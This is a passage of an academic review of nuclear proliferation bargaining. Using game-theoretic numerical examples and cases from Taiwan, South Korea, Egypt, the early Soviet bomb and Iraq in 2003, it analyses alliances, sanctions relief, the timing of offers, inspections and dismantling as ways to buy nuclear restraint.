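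The case also shows that it is hard to know what reassures an ally. After President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, West German leaders began to consider a bomb again. Miller concludes that troops and consultation were not enough to reassure them, and that Gerzhoy leaves open what a protector has to offer.

Lanoszka objects that if fear of abandonment makes a state want nuclear weapons, a threat to abandon it should make it want them more. He adds that such threats are hard to carry out because ending a treaty takes time, frightens other allies, and may tempt an enemy to attack. He thinks domestic politics explains West Germany's decisions on the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than American threats do.

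The numerical example suggests that a conditional threat can still work. If the ally would leave a state that builds, the value of building falls from 4.9 to 4.0, which is no more than the value of restraint. But the state must also believe that the ally will stay if it does not build. If it expects to lose the ally either way, it builds, because building is worth 3.9 and restraint only 3.0. Lanoszka's objection therefore applies best to a protector that already seems to be leaving, as the United States did under Carter in 1977.

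Taiwan was in that position for most of the 1970s. It had begun a weapons program in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, and Nixon's opening to China then made American protection look temporary. The United States repeatedly extracted promises of restraint, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the American ambassador not to express satisfaction with them. In 1978 the Americans discovered a secret enrichment program and had it closed. They stopped further work in the 1980s, after the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute defected and told them about it.

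Debs and Monteiro count Taiwan as a case where threats against a weak ally worked, because Taiwan depended on whatever American support it could still get. Lanoszka gives more credit to American intelligence. The two explanations are compatible, because the United States could punish only the weapons work it found.

A country that protects another takes on added costs and the risk of being drawn into foreign wars, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes as part of any serious alliance. The protector may also find it hard to leave. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) examines how the United States tried and failed to withdraw its troops from Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War. That difficulty makes a promise to stay more credible, but it also weakens any threat to leave. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a smaller American military role abroad, acknowledged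 in January 2025 that pushing allies to do more for their own defense could lead some to want nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear technology as payment

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, subject to controls on its use. South Korea and Taiwan received their first reactors this way. South Korea's was too small to generate electricity or make material for a bomb, and South Korean scientists used it for research and medical isotopes. But people gain training by running even a small reactor, and having one helps to establish research institutes. A weapons program could later use both the people and the institutes.

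Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, argued in 2009 that civilian nuclear help makes recipients more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they face security threats. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which supports part of this argument.

Debs and Monteiro criticize research that explains the spread of nuclear weapons by the supply of technology. A country that already wants a bomb is more likely to ask for nuclear help, so the help may follow from the ambition instead of causing it. They also point out that many countries received extensive help and never built a weapon, while others built one despite restrictions on supply. These are good reasons not to treat civilian help as a main cause of proliferation, but such help could still increase latency, because a country can become much more capable of building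 a bomb and still decide not to.

A state that offers technology risks making the weapon cheaper to build, but the technology can also make the receiver dependent on its suppliers. In the example, know-how that halved the weapon's cost raised the price of restraint to 0.45. If the receiver would also lose 0.05 in every period after building the weapon, because suppliers would cut off its reactor fuel and loans, the price falls back to 0.40. South Korea depended on its suppliers in this way by 1975. A reprocessing plant reduces this dependence and gives its owner a source of plutonium. According to Lanoszka, South Korea's agreements with the United States still barred it from reprocessing in 2018.

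The power to cut off supplies is less useful if the supplier is afraid to use it. Almost all of Japan's used reactor fuel came from uranium enriched in the United States, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to a new reprocessing plant at Tokai, but then agreed to let it operate for a two-year trial while Japan postponed its plutonium breeder program. One explanation Lanoszka reports is that the United States did not want to alienate Japan during a Soviet military buildup nearby.

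### Egypt and the Camp David accords

In the Camp David accords of September 1978, Israel agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967. The United States supported the peace with aid, so Israel did not have to provide everything that Egypt received for the settlement. Spaniel discusses the accords as a case of external subsidies.

President Carter used the prospect of American aid, and the threat of withdrawing it, to get concessions from both Egypt and Israel, according to *Jimmy Carter and the United States in the 1979 Egypt-Israel Peace Treaty*. American aid has continued since. Tarafdar, Yost and colleagues (2025), in *From Aid to Mutual Advantage*, put American military financing for Egypt at $1.3 billion a year.

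The return of Sinai and the American money complement each other. The return was a one-time concession that a later Israeli government could have reversed only by fighting. The money comes every year, which gives Egypt a continuing reason to keep the peace. It also strengthens Egypt's army, but the army depends on the United States for spare parts and further weapons.

The evidence that the subsidy bought nuclear restraint is weaker than the evidence that it bought peace. The data Lanoszka reproduces date Egypt's nuclear weapons activity from 1960 to 1974, so it had ended four years before Camp David. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, two years after making peace with Israel. The peace may therefore have helped keep Egypt from returning to a weapons program, but it did not stop an active one.

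### Why sanctions relief is not a gift

A gift makes restraint worth more than the receiver could otherwise have expected. Sanctions relief only ends a punishment, so it may leave the receiver no better off than before the sanctions.

In the main example, suppose that other countries will impose sanctions on a state that builds a bomb. The sanctions start in the next period and reduce the state's payoff by 0.1 per period for as long as it has the weapon. The armed share is then worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the share needed to keep the state from building falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the ordinary share. The threat of sanctions therefore shifts 1.0 from the potential builder, which gets 3.0 instead of 4.0, to the paying state, which keeps 7.0 instead of 6.0.

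Sanctions discourage a state from building weapons only if they depend on whether it builds them. If they will stay in place whether or not it stops, it gains as much from building as it would without them. They also fail if the state expects other countries to get used to its bomb and then lift the sanctions. To influence a state already under sanctions, governments must be willing both to lift them if it stops and to keep them if it does not.

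Lifting sanctions requires little sacrifice, since sanctions usually reduce the trade of the countries that impose them as well. Governments can lift sanctions one at a time and reimpose them if the other side cheats. But the receiver may get less than promised, because foreign companies hesitate to invest in a country that could soon be under sanctions again.

The threat of sanctions seems to work best before a program starts. Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), covers 1950 to 2000. It finds that once the US threat became credible in the late 1970s, sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs but did not stop programs already under way. The countries that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions. This makes sanctions relief a weaker concession, because the governments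 that could receive it are often those that value it least.

Lanoszka doubts that even dependent countries respond so reliably. A US law making unsafeguarded enrichment grounds for cutting off aid took effect in August 1977. Within about a year, American officials found that Taiwan, which relied on the United States for trade and defense, had a secret enrichment program.

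## Why the timing of an offer matters

The builder in the main example accepts 0.40 today because it expects 0.40 tomorrow. But if a country is recovering from a long war, or a rival's program is getting closer to a bomb, the builder has to compare today's offer with the terms it expects later. A deal can fail because the builder expects the concessions to end or because it expects a better offer.

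### When the payments are going to end

In the case Spaniel (2015) studies, the paying state has just come through a long war and is reluctant to start another. This reluctance, called war exhaustion, is why it becomes willing to fight only later.

Suppose a war starting today would lower the paying state's payoff by 0.2 per period, as before, but a war starting next period or later would lower it by only 0.02 per period. If the builder starts its program next period, the paying state can expect 5.8 from attacking and 0.7 + 4.5 = 5.2 from letting the program finish, so it will attack. The builder therefore won't build then, and it will have to accept the ordinary share of 0.3 from next period on. Those shares are worth 2.7 to it today.

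Today the builder can still arm without being attacked, because the paying state would get only 4.0 from attacking but at least 4.5 from letting the program finish, even if it had conceded all of today's prize.

A builder that accepts an offer of x today and does not build gets x + 2.7. If it accepts x and builds anyway, it gets x − 0.9 + 4.5 = x + 3.6. The builder keeps x in both cases, so building is better by 0.9 however large the offer is, even if it is the entire prize for the period.

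The paying state has no reason to offer anything, so it keeps the whole prize for one period and then faces an armed rival. Both states would prefer a steady deal that gives the builder a 0.40 share. But once the paying state's cost of war has fallen, it could cut the builder's share to 0.30 and raise its total from 6.0 to 7.0, and the builder could not stop it.

| Paying state's cost of war per period | What happens | Paying state's total | Builder's total |
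|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | Deal at a share of 0.40 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.02 throughout | Threat of attack, ordinary share of 0.30 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 today, 0.02 from the next period | No offer, the rival builds | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Oddly, the paying state loses by becoming more willing to fight. It would get 6.0 if its cost of war stayed at 0.2, but the prospect of recovery reduces this to 5.5. It would do better if it could limit its recovery. If its cost fell only to 0.1 from the next period on, for example, the threat of attack would not be credible and the deal would hold.

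The builder also has to be fairly sure that its opportunity will end. If the paying state has only a one-in-ten chance of recovering in each period, an offer of about 0.51 per period until it recovers is enough to keep the builder from arming. The higher share compensates the builder for the risk, and the paying state still gets about 5.9. When the chance is above one in three, the offer needed is so large that the paying state would rather face an armed rival.

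The failure also depends on the order of moves. If the paying state could withhold today's payment as soon as it saw construction start, the builder would compare x + 2.7 with 3.6 and accept an offer of 0.9. The paying state would then get 0.1 today and 0.7 in every later period, for a total of 6.4. This is a good result for the paying state, but it requires conceding nine-tenths of everything in dispute immediately, under an arrangement that lets it take the money back only if the builder cheats, which would probably require a third party to hold the money.

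### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

*Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2019) applies this reasoning to the Soviet Union's decision to build nuclear weapons. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In Spaniel's account, the United States was too exhausted to fight a preventive war just after the Second World War, but the Soviet government worried that the Americans might attack later, so it had to build while it safely could. The program was enormous for a devastated country, involving roughly one in every 400 Soviet citizens, so an agreement that avoided it could have saved a lot of resources.

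There is decent evidence that neither the Americans nor the British were ready for another war in 1945. Churchill commissioned a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet forces that July, and his advisers rejected it as infeasible. But there is also evidence that Soviet leaders had reason to fear a war later. Writing about postwar American strategy, Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. By 1962 President Kennedy was willing to run a serious risk of war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, though Stalin could hardly have foreseen that in 1945.

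Exhaustion may not be the main reason the Americans held back. They had very few bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the American stockpile at 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and adds that the bombers lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets. The two countries' conventional forces were roughly even.

A shortage of bombs could produce the same commitment problem as exhaustion, because the problem arises when war is difficult to wage now but will become easier. The American stockpile grew to 50 warheads in 1948 and 170 in 1949, and Soviet leaders could expect an attack to become easier for the Americans even if the American public remained tired of war. But the Soviet Union was recovering quickly, and in May 1949 a committee of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat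 the country. It is therefore uncertain whether a preventive war would soon have become attractive.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that Americans' strong moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the theory because such an aversion, unlike exhaustion, need not fade. If the Americans were never going to attack, the situation was closer to the first row of the table, where the two sides reach a deal.

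The builder acts on what it believes, however, and according to the historians Craig and Radchenko, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use their new weapon against Russia and defeat socialism. This partly fits Spaniel's explanation, since a leader with that belief would not trust concessions to continue. But Craig and Radchenko also hold that Stalin would stop at nothing to get a bomb, which suggests that he would have refused a deal even if the Americans' cost of war had been constant.

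Domestic politics also limited what the United States could offer. According to Craig and Radchenko, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that pursuing it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies. A president in that position cannot make a large concession, whatever he expects from the other side.

The closest thing to an American offer was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the system of control was in place, so the Soviet Union would have had to stop first and trust the Americans to follow. The theory can explain why the Soviet government rejected the plan, but so can Soviet hostility to foreign inspectors. The case for the theory would be much stronger with evidence that Stalin wanted a particular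 concession and turned it down because he expected the Americans to withdraw it later.

### Early deals and late deals

*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) examines when during a nuclear program the two sides can make a deal. Bas and Coe find that, in this theory, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. In Spaniel's model, a deal is possible even without that danger, because it saves the cost of the weapon. Bas and Coe's earlier model leaves out that cost, so war is the only waste a deal can prevent.

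Some researchers conclude that the two sides are most likely to make a deal early, when the weapons program is rudimentary, or late, when the state offering concessions believes the program is close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one depends on the threat of immediate conflict. Even with that threat, a late deal must be more generous to the state building the weapons.

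A modified version of the numerical example illustrates most of this. Suppose building is free and a war would cost the paying state 0.07 per period, whenever it starts. The program needs three periods to get close to a bomb, and the builder receives the ordinary share of 0.3 in the meantime. Once the program is close, there is an even chance that the builder will finish before the paying state finds out and attacks.

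Late in the program, without a deal, the builder can expect half of 5.0 (if it gets the bomb) plus half of 3.0 (if it has to fight), or 4.0. The paying state can expect half of 5.0 plus half of 5.3, or 5.15. Peace without a bomb would give the two states 10 in total, so a deal can save 0.85, and giving the builder any steady share between 0.40 and 0.485 leaves neither side worse off.

The builder could accept such a deal and go on building in secret. If it has an even chance of being attacked before it finishes, cheating is worth x + 3.6, and a share of 0.40 is just enough to deter it. If the state making the offer would never attack, cheating would be worth x + 4.5, and the builder would hold out for 0.50, its full armed share. The threat of war reduces the concession needed for a late deal, although an early deal would still require a smaller one.

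Early in the program, when the builder is three periods away from the dangerous stage, it has to wait for its gamble, which is worth about 3.73 to it at that point. Without a deal, the paying state can expect about 5.65. An offer of 0.38 is worth 3.80 to the builder and leaves the paying state with 6.20, so both prefer the deal.

Cheating on this deal would be worth 3.81 to the builder, slightly more than honoring it. Sanctions of 0.1 in each of the two periods before the program gets close to a bomb would reduce that to about 3.64, enough to make the builder keep its promise. The state making the concessions could not credibly threaten an immediate attack, because it expects 5.5 from waiting and only 5.3 from war.

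Weak punishments may help explain why deals are difficult when the program is one period away from the dangerous stage. Sanctions have no time to hurt before the builder gets there, and the paying state would slightly rather wait than attack (5.34 against 5.3). But weak punishments cannot be the whole explanation in this example. The paying state could make up for them by offering 0.40, the lowest share that would work in a late deal, and this would succeed if both sides had ruled out a deal later on.

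Expectations about later deals matter just as much. Suppose both sides foresee a late deal at a share of 0.43. A builder that is still three periods away then expects 0.81 from those periods and 3.13 from the deal that follows, or about 3.95 in total. It will refuse the early offer of 0.38, which it would have accepted if it had expected a fight.

The state making concessions could raise its early offer to 0.395, but this would leave it with about 6.05, the same as it can expect from waiting for the late deal. Neither side expects a war any more, so a deal early or midway through the program would prevent no waste. A late deal that prevents a war can therefore also be why the builder continued its program for so long.

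### How well the record fits

Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the history of deals over states' nuclear programs and found support for them. The agreements with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 are plausible examples of late deals.

Such a test depends heavily on how one dates the stages of a program. In an earlier test of a theory of preventive attack, Bas and Coe used American intelligence estimates and counted a program as nearing success when the most likely range of completion dates began four years or less in the future. By this measure Iran was nearing success from 2003 to early 2005, but then new developments apparently led the United States to move its estimate to 2010 or later. A program can therefore appear to return to an earlier stage even if no one has dismantled it.

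To outsiders, a program can also appear to skip the late stage. Bas and Coe infer that American intelligence never saw North Korea as nearing success between 1995 and 2006, because by 2001 it had concluded that the country probably already had nuclear weapons. A state that waits until a program looks dangerous before offering concessions may act too late.

A different theory, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), predicts nearly the opposite. In this theory, a state gets the most from its nuclear program at a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much, where a bargain is easiest to reach. With too little, its threat to build puts no pressure on anyone, and with too much, it has difficulty convincing others that it will stop and has to make sacrifices to prove its intentions.

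Some of the disagreement may arise because the two theories measure different things. A country can have a lot of latency without running a weapons program, so a middling level of latency could correspond to an early stage in Bas and Coe's sense. But if both theories describe the same countries at the same moment, they cannot both be right, and there have been so few nuclear bargains that a handful of disputed dates could change which theory the evidence supports.

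### Choosing when to offer

In both theories, the builder judges an offer by what it expects to happen afterward, and a large payment today does little to change its mind. The builder in Spaniel's theory arms because it expects worse terms later, while the one in Bas and Coe's continues its program because it expects better terms. A paying state needs to know which expectation it faces, since the remedies are different.

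If the builder fears that the concessions will end, the state offering them has to make the later ones believable, and a larger first concession will not help. Limiting its own ability to attack might help, as in the example with a cost of war of 0.1, but few governments would weaken themselves to reassure a rival. In the American case, the United States would have had to hold down its growing atomic arsenal in the late 1940s, while Soviet armies were in the middle of Europe.

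If a builder is waiting for a better deal, the paying state should make an early offer and warn that nothing more generous will follow, but it is hard to make that warning convincing. If the builder refuses and its program gets close to a bomb, the paying state's expected payoff is 5.70 with a late deal at 0.43 and only 5.15 without one. The state will then want to make the offer it had ruled out, and a builder that expects this has little reason to believe the warning.

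## Secret programs and inspection

A state can accept the concessions and build in secret. In the main example this does little harm, because the required concession of 0.40 already assumes that the builder receives one more concession during construction. The builder can't gain by hiding the finished weapon either, since it has to reveal the weapon to demand the larger share. If inspectors had a probability t of catching the builder in time for the other state to withhold that last concession, the required concession would be 3.6/(9 + t), or about 0.38 when t is 0.5.

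Secret work done before the deal causes more trouble. A builder that has already secretly spent 0.6 of the weapon's cost of 0.9 would need a share of about 0.47 to stop. If the other state offers 0.40, the builder accepts and still finishes the bomb. The other state may knowingly take that risk, as it does when it is unsure of the builder's costs. Spaniel lists uncertainty about a rival's past work as one reason states still acquire the bomb.

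### Attacking a state that may not be building

Secrecy does more damage when the builder holds back for fear of an attack. With the powerful weapon (p′ = 0.8), the paying state could offer the ordinary share of 0.3 because it would see construction start and would then attack. Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails when the decision to arm is perfectly transparent. When a state can hide its investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival notices. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a program.

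In the example, a builder that is sure it can build unseen and escape attack gets 5.7 from building and 3.0 from restraint, so it builds. If the paying state expects this, it attacks. But a builder that expects an attack would waste its money by building, getting 2.1 instead of 3.0, so it doesn't build. The paying state then has no reason to attack, which makes building worthwhile again, so neither side can settle on a predictable course.

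In the only stable outcome, both sides randomize. In each period the builder builds with a probability of one third and the paying state attacks with a probability of three quarters. Building is then worth 0.75 × 2.1 + 0.25 × 5.7 = 3.0 to the builder, the same as restraint. Waiting is worth 3.4 to the paying state if the builder is building and 4.3 if not, which gives an expected value of 4.0, the same as attacking.

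Two thirds of the attacks therefore hit a state that is not building. War follows nine times in ten, and otherwise the builder gets its weapon. The total for the state offering concessions falls from 7.0 to 4.0. It can't do better by conceding enough to stop a builder it cannot watch, because that share (0.60) would also leave it with 4.0. The probabilities are better read as each side's doubt about what the other will do than as governments choosing at random.

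Lowering the cost of war for the state offering concessions makes its mistaken attacks more common. If that cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the rival risks building weapons only one time in nine, so eight of every nine attacks hit a state that is not building them.

The paying state can avoid this problem even if its detection is imperfect. If it had a 75 percent chance of catching construction in time, building would be worth at most 3.0 to the builder. A slightly higher chance would deter the builder, and the paying state could stop attacking on suspicion.

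### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 and had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in 2003, though it planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programs were still running. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons program for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, so analysts who remembered this were not reassured by a lack of evidence.

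Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could not have solved the problem because they could not prove that no weapons program existed. Coe and Vaynman disagree, arguing that enough inspectors, permanently watching every possible site, would have satisfied the United States, and that the Iraq Survey Group did much the same work after the invasion at modest cost.

In their view, Iraq refused such inspections because they would have endangered Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to search the palaces where Saddam lived and question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and protected him.

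Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. This proves little by itself, because such sites were also good places to hide weapons. Better evidence comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would threaten the regime's internal security.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and that there would have been no war. This seems too confident. The United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and may have wanted more than his disarmament. UN inspectors also returned in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces, and had reported finding no revived nuclear program when the United States invaded four months later. More time for inspections might have changed American minds, but it is also possible that no report would have done so.

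### When progress depends on luck

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the attacker does not know whether its rival is developing weapons. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, it knows that the rival is developing them but not how far the program has progressed. The program has two stages, and in each period the rival has some chance of completing the current one. The other state sometimes learns which stage the program has reached, but often gets no information.

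Bas and Coe prove that, without a deal, the builder always keeps working. If the other state would fight to stop a program in the second stage, it attacks as soon as it learns that the program is there. It may also attack after a long enough silence, because its suspicion grows with time.

Let e be the chance of completing the first stage in a given period and m the chance of completing the second. After i periods without news, the odds that the program is in the second stage and not the first are

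e(r + r² + … + rⁱ), where r = (1 − m)/(1 − e).

The table shows how this works out when one stage is much harder than the other.

| Periods without news | Probability of second stage if e = 0.3, m = 0.1 | Probability of second stage if e = 0.1, m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 7% |
| 2 | 47% | 12% |
| 5 | 77% | 20% |
| 10 | 94% | 24% |
| Limit | 100% | 26% |

If the second stage is harder, the observer eventually becomes almost certain that the program is stuck there. If the first stage is harder, the observer's suspicion that the program has reached the second levels off at about 25 percent, because a builder that had got past the first stage would probably have finished its bomb and revealed it by now. An observer that attacks when its suspicion reaches 77 percent will be wrong about the program's progress in almost a quarter of cases.

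Bas and Coe trace surprise bombs, crises over suspected progress and mistaken wars to the chance timing of two events, the program's advances and the other state's discovery of them. The defection of Saddam's son-in-law led to one such discovery. Bas and Coe report that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain how most encounters between builders and potential attackers turned out.

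They also find that better monitoring, or measures that slow a program, may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that expects good intelligence can wait for it before attacking, and the program may succeed in the meantime. Similarly, rivals have less reason to attack a program that everyone knows is slow.

### How much inspectors have to see

Coe and Vaynman ask why a builder with nothing to hide does not simply open its doors. In their model, secret work costs k per period (so k is no longer the cost of the whole weapon) and succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the paying state notices the attempt with probability t. Three totals complete the description:

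- N is the builder's total once it has the weapon.
- L is the builder's total if the deal breaks down.
- G is what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with a breakdown.

If the paying state relies on spies and satellites alone, a deal is possible when

d[s + t(1 − s)]G ≥ ds(N − L) − k.

The left side is the most the builder can expect to lose by cheating. The paying state can offer the builder at most the whole gain from the deal, and can take that away only if it discovers the cheating, either because the weapon succeeds and the builder reveals it or because someone notices the failed attempt. The right side is what the builder can expect to win by cheating, minus the cost of trying.

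In a numerical example with the same powerful weapon, each period of work costs 0.09 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, which makes N 7.0. Without a deal, the paying state would rather tolerate this slow program than fight. Because the builder hopes to get a weapon, it will accept very little in the meantime, so the paying state can expect about 6.53 and the builder 3.0. The remaining 0.47 is spent on the program and is the most a deal can save. With these figures, the paying state has to notice at least 59 percent of failed attempts.

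A state can sometimes tell from outside whether a rival is building a weapon. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and between the world wars the great powers limited them by treaty without inspections. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

Otherwise the builder has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may also help an attacker. Let W be the paying state's total from attacking a builder whose sites it has inspected. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal with inspections must also satisfy

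W + [sN + (1 − s)L − k/d] ≤ 1/(1 − d).

The bracketed expression is what the builder can secure by expelling the inspectors and then building. The right side is the total value of the prize, now and in the future. If the left side is larger, no division of the prize can keep both states in the deal. In the example, the builder can secure 3.3 out of 10, so the deal can hold only if W is at most 6.7.

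Without inspections, an attack is worth only 4.0 to the paying state, so inspectors would have to reveal a lot to break this deal. Their findings would be enough if they raised the paying state's chance of victory from 60 to 75 percent and cut its cost of war from 0.2 to below 0.08. Inspectors who learned how to get past a dictator's bodyguards might do that, since a coup has a much lower cost than an invasion.

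More access raises both t and W. A deal requires a level of access that lets the paying state see enough but still leaves the builder safe. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, such a level would always exist, however tempting the weapon. Their result assumes that the builder can't make much progress between inspections.

Some activities are much easier to inspect than others. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few in number, and they often contain little else that is secret. Turning nuclear material into a warhead is quick, small-scale work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors might have to visit many military bases to rule it out.

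Between the wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how weak those forces were. France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany, might then have stopped believing the promise.

Careful design can reduce the danger that inspections will expose military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not safely accept them on its own territory. Later in the decade American officials proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The two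 countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented. A government that wants to keep building weapons has an incentive to cite security when it refuses inspectors, so internal records such as Saddam's tapes are better evidence of its motives than its public objections.

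Neutral inspectors could in principle report only whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. But that state may fear that its enemy has infiltrated the inspectors, as in Iraq, and the state offering concessions may fear that the inspectors will withhold evidence of cheating.

### What happens after inspectors find something

Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but the paying state decides how to respond. In the slow program above, it would get 4.0 from an attack and 6.53 from letting the deal lapse, so it could not credibly threaten war even with photographs of the secret plant. Its only usable threat is to stop paying. If the builder doubts that threat too, better inspections won't help. The builder then risks losing its share only if the weapon succeeds, so its expected loss is about 0.04 against an expected gain of 0.27.

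If the builder could finish the powerful weapon in one period, the same photographs would have a very different effect, because the paying state would prefer to attack rather than wait.

A state that finds evidence of cheating may also keep it secret. According to work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, which Coe and Vaynman cite, publishing such evidence can make later cheating harder to detect or weaken other states' reasons to comply. A state that stays silent can still end its own concessions, but it will struggle to persuade other contributors to end theirs.

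### Why a builder might destroy its own equipment

When outsiders cannot see enough of a weapons program to trust the state running it, the state can make its promise of restraint more believable by dismantling facilities. This makes weapons more expensive for it to build. In his chapter *You Get What You Give* (2019), on nuclear reversal (the slowing, stopping or dismantling of a weapons program), Spaniel found that a state can sometimes benefit from raising its own building costs.

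If the builder destroys enough equipment to double the cost of each period's secret work, from 0.09 to 0.18, it gains less from cheating. The deal also saves more, because the program it replaces would be more expensive. The paying state then needs to notice only about 12 percent of failed attempts, down from 59 percent.

If it can in fact notice 30 percent, a deal that was impossible before the demolition is now possible. The builder's total rises from 3.0 to about 3.54. The paying state's total falls slightly, from 6.53 to 6.46, but it accepts the deal because without one it would now get only 6.05.

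Demolition is also easier to verify than restraint. Foreign observers can watch a state blow up a plant in an afternoon, but they would have to watch the whole country indefinitely to know that it was building nothing. Demolition helps only if it makes building weapons harder, though. A state with a second, hidden plant can destroy the known one and still build weapons, a concern that North Korea's secret enrichment work later raised.

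A builder that destroys too much loses the threat that keeps the payments coming. In this example, that happens once the destruction has more than quadrupled the cost of its secret work. If the builder dismantles before the payments arrive, it also has to trust the paying state to send them.

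## Why the paying state may not keep its promise

Once a builder dismantles its program, it loses the threat that kept the payments coming. If dismantling raises the cost of the weapon in the main example from 0.9 to 2.0, the paying state can safely cut the builder's share from 0.40 to the ordinary 0.30. The paying state may sincerely promise not to do this, but it gains 0.10 in every period by breaking the promise.

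### What a builder needs before it dismantles

A builder that foresees the cut faces the same choice as one whose rival is recovering from a long war. Its later shares are worth 2.7 today, while refusing and building the weapon is worth 3.6, so it needs a first payment of at least 0.9. If its alternative is the steady deal at 0.40, which is worth 4.0, it needs a first payment of at least 1.3. That is more than a whole period's prize, so the paying state would have to find the rest elsewhere.

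The payment must also depend on the dismantling. Neither side wants to go first, because a builder that already has the 0.9 does better to keep it and build, while a paying state does better to offer only 0.30 once its rival has dismantled.

| What happens | Paying state's total | Builder's total |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, the rival builds | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Steady deal at 0.40, nothing dismantled | 6.0 | 4.0 |
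| 0.9 in exchange for dismantling | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Builder dismantles first and gets no extra payment | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Paying state pays 0.9 first and the rival builds anyway | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The more the builder doubts that it will be paid, the larger the promised payment has to be. If it thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of receiving the payment after it dismantles its program, and expects the ordinary share otherwise, the promised payment has to be 1.5. The paying state would promise at most 1.8, because beyond that it would rather let the builder continue. If the builder puts the chance of payment below 40 percent, it will reject any promise the paying state is willing to make.

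The builder can protect itself by keeping part of its capability. If dismantling raised the cost of the weapon only to 1.35, the price of restraint would be 0.35, and the first payment would need to be only 0.45. The paying state would then keep paying 0.35, because the builder could still build the weapon if it were paid less.

### Concessions that change who is stronger

States bargain over many things that also affect their strength in the next round of bargaining, including weapons programs. Fearon (1996) studies this problem using territory in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In each period, one of two states proposes a division of land, and the other accepts it or fights. The share each state holds determines its odds of winning a war in the next period.

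Fearon proves that the states never fight as long as a small transfer of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, even though each concession leaves the conceding state weaker when the next demand comes. The proposing state asks for just little enough that the other would rather give in, and then asks again. In the simplest version, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the land. If a war would cost the conceding state the equivalent of one period's income from all the land, and the discount factor is 0.9, it gives up 1 percent of all the land in every period. A state that begins with half of the land has none left after fifty periods. If the land had no military value, the other state could demand 10 percent at once but could get no more after that.

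These losses eventually stop at a stable division if extra land adds little to a state's military strength. If it adds a lot, the state that starts out weaker keeps losing land until it has almost nothing.

Fearon's peaceful result can fail if a small concession causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war, as when a state gives up a river line or a commanding height. The usual commitment problem then returns, and the state asked for the concession may prefer to fight. Giving up a nuclear program could cause such a jump. Chadefaux mentions a state's first nuclear weapon as a capability that can't be finely divided. A rising state that gives up too little won't satisfy its rival, but if it gives up too much, it becomes the side that has to worry about the other breaking its promises.

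Chadefaux is more optimistic about cases where capabilities can be divided. In his model, an offer combines a share of the territory with a share of the military capabilities, so a state can take more land today in return for less power tomorrow. He proves that two states that can bargain this way never fight, no matter how large the coming power shift is. The first payment of 0.9 in the example is the same kind of exchange.

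But his result holds for two states, and most countries have more than one rival. Disarming to satisfy one rival leaves a state weaker against the others, and Chadefaux shows that the state may therefore prefer war to disarming. Leaders also face dangers at home. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval limitation treaty that many right-wing politicians and the army regarded as treason. A gunman shot him that November, and he died of his wounds the following year.

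### The assurance dilemma

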